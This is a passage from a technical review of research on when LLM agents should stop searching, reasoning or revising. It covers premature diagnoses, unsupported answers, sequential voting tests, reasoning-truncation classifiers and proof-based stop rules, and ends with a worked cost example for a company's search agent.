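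A second intervention tests more directly for forgetting. Kausik and colleagues replaced the growing conversation with a list of at most six items, containing established facts and open questions. Performance on questions that require several linked facts improved by up to 11.4 per cent. One would expect this improvement if agents had been losing track of earlier evidence. However, better planning could also explain it, because a separate call to a language model chose the facts and added new questions.

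### Diagnoses submitted too early

To show that a stop was premature, a researcher needs to know when the evidence became sufficient and what would have happened if the agent had continued. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides both. The researchers turned 1,050 published medical cases into sequences of about 26 findings each. A model sees one finding at a time and either waits or chooses one of ten diagnoses, which ends the case.

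Three language models independently marked the first finding at which the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but the right one, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. This point came after 21 findings on average. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged 94 per cent of them accurately labeled.

The researchers tested nine models. To see how much early submissions hurt the results, they reran the cases in which a model had submitted before the evidence was sufficient. In the reruns, the software turned every early submission into a wait. Once the evidence was sufficient, the model could again choose to submit or wait. The table shows five of the models.

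| | Cases submitted early | Cases never submitted | Accuracy on the early cases, original run | Accuracy on the same cases, early submission blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 18% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 9% | 47% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 37% | 37% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17% | 31% | 46% | 77% |

Blocking early submissions raised accuracy on these cases by 30 to 48 percentage points across the nine models. Answers changed from wrong to right in 33 to 51 per cent of the cases, and from right to wrong in only 2 to 6 per cent. This strongly suggests that the models had stopped too early, because they did better on the same cases when they received more evidence.

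Feng and colleagues also report that in 49 to 78 per cent of cases with a wrong early submission, the model ranked the right diagnosis first once it had sufficient evidence. They measured this by reading the model's probabilities on a separate copy of the case, so the figure reflects what the model could recognize rather than what it submitted in the reruns.

The blocked runs do not show why the models stopped early, because waiting for more evidence would help whatever the cause. Some other measurements narrow the possibilities. When seven of the models reasoned at length before each action, they submitted early in 94 to 99.7 per cent of cases. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on submitted cases fell from 59 to 14 per cent, while its leading diagnosis was ahead of the next by an average of 99 percentage points. Its confidence would have passed almost any bound, so a low bound is an unlikely explanation,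 and it seems more likely that the model overrated the evidence.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash behaved differently. With reasoning, it submitted early in 97 per cent of cases, but its leading diagnosis was ahead by only 36 points on average. This fits a low bound or a push toward stopping better than it fits extreme confidence. Both readings are tentative because the researchers measured the probabilities after the model had written its reasoning. A model that has just written down a diagnosis will naturally assign it a high probability, so the decision could have caused the confidence. Measuring the probabilities before the reasoning as well would show how much the reasoning adds to the confidence.

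Tests with misleading findings show overrating more directly. After the evidence had ruled out a wrong diagnosis, the models received a new finding that favored it. When that finding was strong, their final rankings put the right diagnosis first 4 to 18 percentage points less often than when it was weaker. The earlier evidence should have been decisive, so the models were giving the new finding too much weight.

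The results on order are harder to interpret. Reordering the findings before the sufficient point changed the outcome in 29 to 53 per cent of cases. But order can also affect a correct accumulator, because strong evidence placed first may bring the total to a bound before the rest arrives. A more telling result is that, for eight of the models, runs ended differently in 6 to 21 per cent of cases even when both orders had reached the sufficient point with the same evidence and similar beliefs. Yet changing only the letters attached to the diagnoses altered 10 to 29 per cent of outcomes in the full set, so order may matter no more than other irrelevant details of the prompt.

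The study also cannot rule out urgency. Feng and colleagues tried to predict whether a waiting model would submit at the next turn, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on how far the case had progressed scored 0.833, and adding the model's confidence raised this only to 0.835. Urgency that grows with time could produce this result, but so could evidence accumulation, because decisive tests usually come late in a medical case. A time-matched comparison using the reordered cases could help separate the two explanations.

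DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, also in the table, showed the opposite failure. They submitted early less often than the Qwen models but left about a third of cases unanswered. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted early in 11 per cent of cases and never answered in 60 per cent. A high done bound would explain this pattern, but so would evidence that does not affect the model's action. Waiting was also risky because, on average, only about four findings remained after the sufficient point. The instructions did not tell the models how many findings there were or that an unanswered case counted as a failure.

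### Answers without good evidence

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined early answers in ordinary search tasks. Their benchmark, SeekBench, contains 190 runs labeled by experts. They then had GPT-4.1-mini label another 28,493 runs by agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. A search result counts as good evidence if it is both clear and sufficient.

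The paper reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5 per cent of runs. But its table gives 35.3 per cent for the same group as the share of runs that ended in an answer without reaching good evidence. The two figures would agree if the higher one were a percentage of only the runs that ended in an answer, and about 46 per cent of runs did. The lower figure is safer to use because the paper defines it explicitly.

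| | Answered without ever reaching good evidence | Reached good evidence but did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no additional training | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained agents, overall | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Search-R1 (one of the trained agents) | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Agents lower in the table give fewer unsupported answers but more often fail to answer when they could. Higher done bounds in these agents would produce this trade-off. For Search-R1, however, underrating the evidence is at least as good an explanation, because the agent often dismissed results from a working source in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

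Shao and colleagues also compared how quickly agents answered when they had seen good evidence and when they had seen none. If good evidence caused stopping, agents that had seen it should have answered sooner. The difference was very small for the untrained model and only slightly larger for the trained agents. The agents may have stopped based on how many turns had passed, or their bounds may have been so low that good evidence made little difference.

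The labels limit what these findings can show about accumulation. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each search result answered the query that produced it, not whether all the results together answered the original question. An agent that correctly combined two partial results would therefore appear to have answered too soon. An agent could also receive a good result for a minor query while still lacking the main fact.

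The trained agents were right 31.6 per cent of the time when they answered on good evidence and 8.4 per cent of the time when they answered without supporting evidence. Harder questions could cause both the weak evidence and the errors, so the gap does not show that searching longer would have helped. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found that agents often answered with insufficient support even when they could retrieve more. It also found that their later queries became less productive, so a higher done bound might have added searches without adding much evidence.

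### Low standards and misplaced confidence

An agent that submits too early may rate its evidence as weak and submit anyway, or it may rate the evidence as strong. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a medical agent whose harness records two quantities that can help separate these cases. Whenever the agent tries to finish, the harness calculates how widely the agent's probabilities are spread over the possible diagnoses and what share of the sections in the patient's record the agent has opened.

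Widely spread probabilities at that moment suggest a low bound or urgency. If one diagnosis has nearly all the probability but the agent has opened little of the record, a biased start or overrated evidence is more likely. The amount of the record opened is a crude measure, because some sections are much more useful than others. An agent that opened only the section with the decisive test could be confident and correct.

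A biased start should also be visible at the beginning of the run. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) records whether a model names the right answer before that answer first appears in the retrieved evidence. Such an early answer suggests that the model is relying on memory or a guess. It isn't an error by itself, since a model that remembers the answer has good reason to search less. The measure covers only right answers, so an analyst would also need to track early wrong ones. The bias is harmful if the agent later submits those wrong answers after less evidence than it requires for other answers.

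Outside question answering, it is often harder to tell when the evidence is sufficient. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) had seven agents update software documentation and audited 1,267 of the resulting changes. In 30 per cent, the agent edited the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. In 33 per cent, it missed decisive evidence and relied on assumptions instead. The agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so early stopping isn't limited to small models.

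An agent that stops at the first plausible page may have a low bound, or it may not know that other pages need changing. To find out which, an analyst could pause the agent just before it submits and ask a scratch copy of it how likely it is that every affected page is now correct. A low estimate would mean the agent accepts work it believes may be incomplete. If the estimate is high, the agent has misjudged how much work remains, and raising its bound would help only if further searching corrected that belief.

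## Imposing or training a stopping rule

If an agent has no usable bound of its own, engineers can build one into the harness or train one into the model. The forced-answer rule that Zhang and colleagues tested is a simple harness bound that makes the agent answer after five useless results in a row. Other methods track repeated answers to one question, a single passage of reasoning, or the progress of a whole run.

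### Repeated answers to one question

A language model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times. Taking the most common of 40 answers tends to improve accuracy, but it takes 40 times as much computation as answering once, and most of that is wasted if the first few answers agree. *CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's sequential test to stop sampling sooner.

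The test used by Lee and colleagues amounts to stopping when one answer leads by three votes. It looks only at the two most common answers so far and compares two hypotheses: that both are equally likely, and that the leader receives 50.01 per cent of the votes that go to either. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.05 and β to 0.949976, which by Wald's formulas gives an upper threshold of 1.0005 and a lower one of 0.99997. Each vote for the leader multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.0002, so a two-vote lead gives 1.0004, just below the upper threshold, and a three-vote lead gives 1.0006, just above it. The ratio practically never reaches the lower threshold, because the software always treats whichever answer is ahead as the favored one.

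This rule saved 64 to 89 per cent of the tokens that 40 answers would have used. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and by 0.7 points on school mathematics. On competition mathematics, it stayed the same in two settings and rose from 70 to 80 per cent in the third, a difference of only three problems. However, the rule does not keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because even if two answers were equally likely, one would eventually lead by three, after nine votes on average.

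A lead of three is strong evidence for some questions and weak for others. Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, derived the best rule when the model's typical pattern of answers is known. The rule stops once the probability that the current leader really is the model's most likely answer reaches a target, 1 − δ. With only two possible answers, of which the likelier has probability p, this means stopping at a lead of

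log [(1 − δ)/δ] / log [p/(1 − p)], rounded up

For a target of 95 per cent, an 80–20 split requires a lead of three, which takes about five answers on average. A 60–40 split requires a lead of eight and about 37 answers.

The exact calculation becomes slow when there are many possible answers. Huang and colleagues proved that counting the top two answers separately and grouping the rest together loses nothing as the target approaches certainty, provided the pattern is known. In a simulation with eight possible answers and a 95 per cent target, this version needed 12.4 answers on average, compared with 24.6 for an older rule that does not use the pattern. The older rule exceeded the target by more, finding the most likely answer 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 96.4 per cent for the newer version.

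In practice the pattern has to be learned from earlier questions. On a set of common-sense questions with a 99 per cent target, learned patterns reduced Qwen-2.5-72B's average number of answers from 8.0 to 6.2, with no loss of accuracy. In a new domain without past data, the method reverts to the older rule.

### Why an agent's steps are different

Wald's mathematics suits repeated answers because each answer starts from the same prompt and can't influence the others, so for a given question they are independent draws with fixed probabilities. Huang and colleagues guaranteed this in their tests by drawing their sequences at random from recorded answers.

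An agent's steps are neither independent nor identically distributed. The agent's search at step 8 depends on what it read at step 7, and an edit can change every later test's chance of passing. For example, once GLM 5.1 had misread one clue about the state bird, the clues it then fitted to that mistake provided very little evidence. It might have read the clue correctly in a fresh run. The vote test could therefore work on the final answers of complete runs, but each vote would require a whole run.

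Even with independent answers, the test finds what the model most often says, which may be wrong.

### Cutting reasoning short

A rule can also end the reasoning an agent writes before an action without ending the run. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) introduces one such rule, StreamStop. A separate small model reads the agent's reasoning every 16 tokens, and a classifier on top of it decides whether to wait or stop.

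To train the classifier, Oh and Lee recorded complete reasoning and had the agent choose an action from each partial version. Stopping at checkpoint t earns γᵗ if the action matches the one chosen after full reasoning, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a match is ρ₁ at checkpoint t₁ and ρ₂ at a later checkpoint t₂, waiting is worthwhile when

(log ρ₂ − log ρ₁) / (t₂ − t₁) ≥ −log γ

With γ = 0.99, a rise from 60 to 70 per cent justifies at most 15 more checkpoints, or 240 tokens. The table gives the results for this setting in a simulated shop and simulated science tasks.

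| | Success with full reasoning | Success with StreamStop | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 42.8% | 42% |
| WebShop, Nemotron-3-Nano | 34.5% | 36.3% | 39% |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3.8-27B | 52.1% | 49.2% | 52% |
| ScienceWorld, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.1% | 46.1% | 18% |

Success varied by up to five points between repetitions, so these figures don't rule out a small loss. In the first row, the agent succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time with a fixed budget that used about as many tokens, so choosing when to stop seems to have a benefit beyond that of shorter reasoning. The training target is the agent's own eventual action, right or wrong, so StreamStop also learns to preserve the agent's mistakes.

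In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) changed the reasoning model itself. They prompted the model for an answer at up to 40 points in recorded reasoning and found where the answer stopped changing. They then trained the model to produce its end-of-reasoning marker from that point on and to withhold it before then. In the accumulation model, this point is the last time the path is at zero, which can be identified only after the path has ended, so the trained model has to predict it from the reasoning so far.

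On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Settle cut Qwen3-4B's average response from 4,829 to 2,904 tokens, and accuracy fell from 95.2 to 94.7 per cent. Capping the original model at 4,096 tokens gave 87.7 per cent accuracy with an average of 3,115 tokens. Settle uses a training weight in place of an explicit threshold. The weight sets how heavily to penalize reasoning past the stable point, and a larger weight reduced both length and accuracy. Training also needed a penalty for changing the model's other predictions. Without it, the model repeated the marker or gave no final answer, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

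Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, combined early stopping with deferral to a larger model. Their agent runs on a small model, and a classifier uses that model's hidden states to estimate whether the next action has settled. The classifier uses an exponential moving average, a form of leaky accumulation, and reasoning ends once its score crosses a threshold. If the small model then assigns its chosen action a low probability, the larger model takes over that step.

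The researchers tested candidate pairs of thresholds on calibration tasks. They kept only the pairs that passed a statistical test for both a minimum success rate and a maximum rate of calls to the larger model, then chose the pair that used the least reasoning. In a household-robot simulation with 150 calibration runs and 20 candidate pairs, a pair must succeed in about 95 runs (63 per cent) to be certified as having a success rate of at least 52 per cent. The guarantee has 90 per cent confidence and holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.

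Across programming, question answering and the robot tasks, the method used 43 to 65 per cent less reasoning than the same system with full reasoning and calibrated calls to the larger model. Stopping early without calls to the larger model severely reduced success on the robot tasks, where one bad action affects the rest of the run. Savings measured on single answers may therefore not carry over to long runs.

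### Ending a whole run

A harness can impose a give-up bound by ending a run that seems certain to fail. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a check after each of an agent's first six rounds. At each check, a classifier estimates the chance of failure from the model's hidden state, and the harness ends the run if the estimate exceeds that round's threshold.

A successful run has to pass every check. If each of six checks passes 98 per cent of successful runs, between 88 and 98 per cent will pass all six, depending on whether the checks reject different runs or the same ones. Multiplying the six rates would be correct only if the errors were independent, and successive rounds of one run are not independent. Ruan and colleagues therefore simulated 46,656 combinations of settings on recorded runs and chose the one that saved the most while keeping a target share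 of the successes.

With three small models in two simulated environments, keeping 90 per cent of successes saved 25 to 60 per cent of generated tokens. Keeping 95 per cent saved 14 to 45 per cent, and keeping 97 per cent saved 7 to 32 per cent. At the 90 per cent target, an agent that normally succeeds on half its tasks would succeed on only 45 per cent, unless it used the saved tokens for successful retries.

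The hidden states predicted failure from the first round, while measures of visible behavior became informative only around the third or fourth. Such an early prediction probably reflects the model's initial estimate of the task's difficulty more than accumulated evidence. It is useful for saving computation, but it could also make the harness abandon important hard tasks.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tests a stopping rule for a loop in which one agent drafts an answer and another criticizes it. The rule converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stops the loop after two consecutive revisions that each differ from the previous draft by a distance below 0.06. On 60 questions, the rule used 38 per cent fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality.

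But simply stopping after three rounds saved 53 per cent, and stopping after one saved 86 per cent, also with no detectable loss. Revision wasn't improving these answers, so any early stop looked good. A version that had a language model grade every draft used more than twice as many tokens as the six-round loop. Experiments on stopping rules should include the best fixed cap on rounds as a comparison, since here it beat the more sophisticated rule.

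Revision can also make an answer worse. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derived a rule for loops in which a verifier checks a plan and a repairer rewrites it. The harness collects eight verifier votes and uses Bayes' rule to update b, the probability that the plan is correct. If a repair fixes a wrong plan with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β, the expected gain from another repair is

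(1 − b)α − bβ

If a repair fixes a wrong plan with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β, its expected gain is zero when the agent's belief that the plan is correct, b, equals α/(α + β). The agent should repair below that bound and submit at or above it. For example, if repairs fix 30 per cent of wrong plans and break 20 per cent of correct ones, the bound is 60 per cent. At a belief of 70 per cent, another repair would lower the chance of a correct plan to 65 per cent. To account for the resources a repair uses, the rule can require a minimum gain τ, which moves the bound to (α − τ)/(α + β). Unlike Wald's test, this rule allows for the agent's actions changing whether the plan is correct.

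Wu and colleagues estimated the error rates from repeated votes and up to 300 labelled repairs. The table shows the share of correct final plans on school mathematics. Verifier discrimination is how much more often the verifier accepts a correct plan than a wrong one. The fallback replaces a plan only if the new one gets at least five more votes, without using the estimates.

| | Verifier discrimination | No repair | Five repairs | Calibrated rule | Fallback |
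|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, repairs mostly helpful | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, repairs mostly harmful | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repairs mostly harmful | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 8B, repairs mostly harmful | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the second row, the rule beats five repairs by more than 60 points, but its advantage over no repair is not statistically significant. In the last row, the verifier accepts wrong plans almost as often as correct ones, and the stopping rule built on estimates from its votes performs very badly. Eight votes from one verifier may also share the same mistake.

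### Requiring proof instead of a total

In an accumulator, strong evidence for one part of a task can outweigh missing evidence for another. An agent that has to report sales for five regions might have excellent figures for four and a guess for the fifth, and its total evidence could still pass the done bound. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested a rule that prevents this by not summing evidence.

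A specification written in advance lists every claim the answer must contain. For each claim, the agent cites the tool results that support it and the calculation it used. The harness checks that each result exists, came from a successful call, and covers the right subject and dates. It then repeats the calculation. The agent may finish only if every claim passes.

In simulated data-lookup tasks, Liu started agents from points where they still lacked necessary evidence. They finished anyway in 40 of 66 runs under a controller taken from existing software, and in none under the proof rule. When runs that began with complete evidence are included, the proof rule produced properly supported answers in 97 of 132 runs, compared with 92 of 132 for the controller. The proof rule used about 0.9 more turns and 4,700 more tokens per run.

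The guarantee is only as reliable as the specification and the record of tool results, since a false document can support a false claim. The tests also used faults of known types. Many tasks have no such specification. For example, no list of claims would prove that an essay is finished. The rule also controls only submission, so an agent that can never prove its answer still needs a bound for giving up.

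### Training on nearly identical histories

Training a model to copy successful runs is a risky way to teach it when to stop. Successful conversations tend to be long, so the model can learn to stop based on length alone. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses training examples designed to prevent a model from relying on length alone.

The labelled examples came from simulated conversations in which a doctor questions a patient. After each answer, a separate model attempted the diagnosis 50 times to estimate the chance of success at that point. Each "stop" example ended with a question whose answer raised this chance by at least 50 percentage points. The matching "continue" example replaced that last question with another whose answer left the chance below 30 per cent. GPT-4o added a written explanation to each example.

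Both versions have the same number of turns, so a rule based only on the number of turns stops at that turn with the same probability, h, in each. It is right with probability h on one version and 1 − h on the other, which averages to one half whatever the value of h. The model can therefore learn to get both right only by using the content. The time-matched contrast removes the effect of time from an analysis in the same way.

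In three example conversations, a model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, whatever the patient had said, while a model trained on the pairs became much more likely to stop just when the decisive fact arrived. On new conversations, the full method reached the right diagnosis more often than a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions, set to match the method's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which were not in the training data, but ordinary training did worse than the fixed rule there.

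Adding written explanations to the training made stopping rates change more smoothly during a conversation, but it reduced accuracy on 102 conversations from new pairs. The model trained on pairs alone made the right decision 85 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the full method, which included explanations, and 57 per cent for the untrained model.

Length also remained a partial clue to the label, because pairs made up only about 40 per cent of the final training set and the rest were shorter conversations labelled "continue". In a separate version for mathematics, the "continue" examples were earlier parts of the same reasoning, so the two examples in each pair differed in length as well as content.

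These pairs don't train a model to accumulate evidence either. In each pair, the last answer determines the correct choice, so a model could succeed by checking only whether the latest result is decisive. Training a model to add up weak evidence would require pairs that end with the same result but differ earlier.

### Working bounds and the model inside

When a harness rule improves results, the signal it uses may contain useful information, or the agent may just have been running too long. The random judgments that Zhang and colleagues used as a control help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the improvement doesn't show that the model itself has a bound or keeps a running total, because the harness applies the rule from outside the model.

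The same caution applies to classifiers that read hidden states. The agents that Ruan and colleagues studied continued many runs that a classifier could already identify as likely to fail, which suggests that this information had little influence on whether the agents stopped.

Unlike an imposed rule, a trained rule has the model decide when to stop without outside help. Better stopping after training doesn't show how the model decided to stop before training, and the trained model could be relying on the latest result or on some clue in the training data. Researchers would need to repeat the time-matched test on the trained model.

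### Choosing a rule for one agent

Suppose a company's agent answers staff questions by searching internal documents, and can pass a question to an employee. The documents contain the answer to 80 per cent of questions. If the answer is there, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, however many searches have already failed. A search costs 5 cents and passing on a question costs $1.

Another search is worth making if its chance of success times $1 exceeds its 5-cent cost, so the agent should continue while that chance is above 5 per cent and then give up. The table shows the chance after each number of failed searches, and how it changes if fewer questions have answers or the search tool gets worse.

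| Useless searches so far | Original conditions | Only half of questions have answers | Search finds an existing answer 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | 10% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 6 | 2.9% | 0.8% | 10% |
| Stop after | 6 searches | 4 searches | 10 searches |

Real searches are not independent, so the company should measure these chances instead of calculating them. It can let the agent make 15 searches on each of 1,000 past questions and record how often the next search succeeds after each number of failures. The estimates for later searches will be rough, because about 210 questions would still be open after six searches and the seventh would succeed on about six of them. Those data would be compatible with a true chance anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent.

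So far, the rule is the same as a cap of six searches, because every run still going has seen only useless results. A better signal would distinguish between runs at the same step. Suppose that after four useless searches, 40 per cent of the runs still going have found a document on the right subject. If the next search succeeds in 22 per cent of those runs and 2 per cent of the others, the agent should stop early in the others, which saves at least 3 cents per search avoided. If the two rates are nearly equal, the company should use the plain cap. The signal should also ignore repeated queries.

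The agent needs a separate threshold for submitting an answer. If a wrong answer costs $5 and passing the question on costs $1, the agent should submit only when its chance of being right exceeds 80 per cent. Below that, the expected cost of an error is more than $1. The company can estimate this chance from past answers, and can require each answer to include a quotation that the harness can find in the cited document.

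The harness also needs a hard cap, for example 12 searches of any kind, because an agent that keeps rewording one query might never make six different searches. The harness should reserve one more action for passing on the question. If the cap ends more than a few per cent of runs, the stopping rule isn't working as intended.

Before relying on the rule, the company should test it on new questions against the best plain cap. Doubling the hard cap should not change most stopping points. If the agent stops later, it is responding to its budget, as the smaller search agents did.

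The company should then change the mix of questions and the quality of the search tool. If only half the questions have answers, keeping the six-search rule costs about 3 cents more per question than stopping after four. A worse search tool does more damage, raising the share of answerable questions that the agent wrongly passes on with six searches from 1.6 to 18 per cent.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rule keeps at least 95 per cent of successes, the company needs to test it on at least 59 runs that would have succeeded, and the rule must stop none of them. Showing that it keeps at least 99 per cent, with the same confidence, takes 299 such runs. Once the rule is in use, the company cannot tell which stopped runs would have succeeded. Letting a random tenth of them continue in the background would show how often the rule stops a run wrongly and when the threshold needs to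 change.
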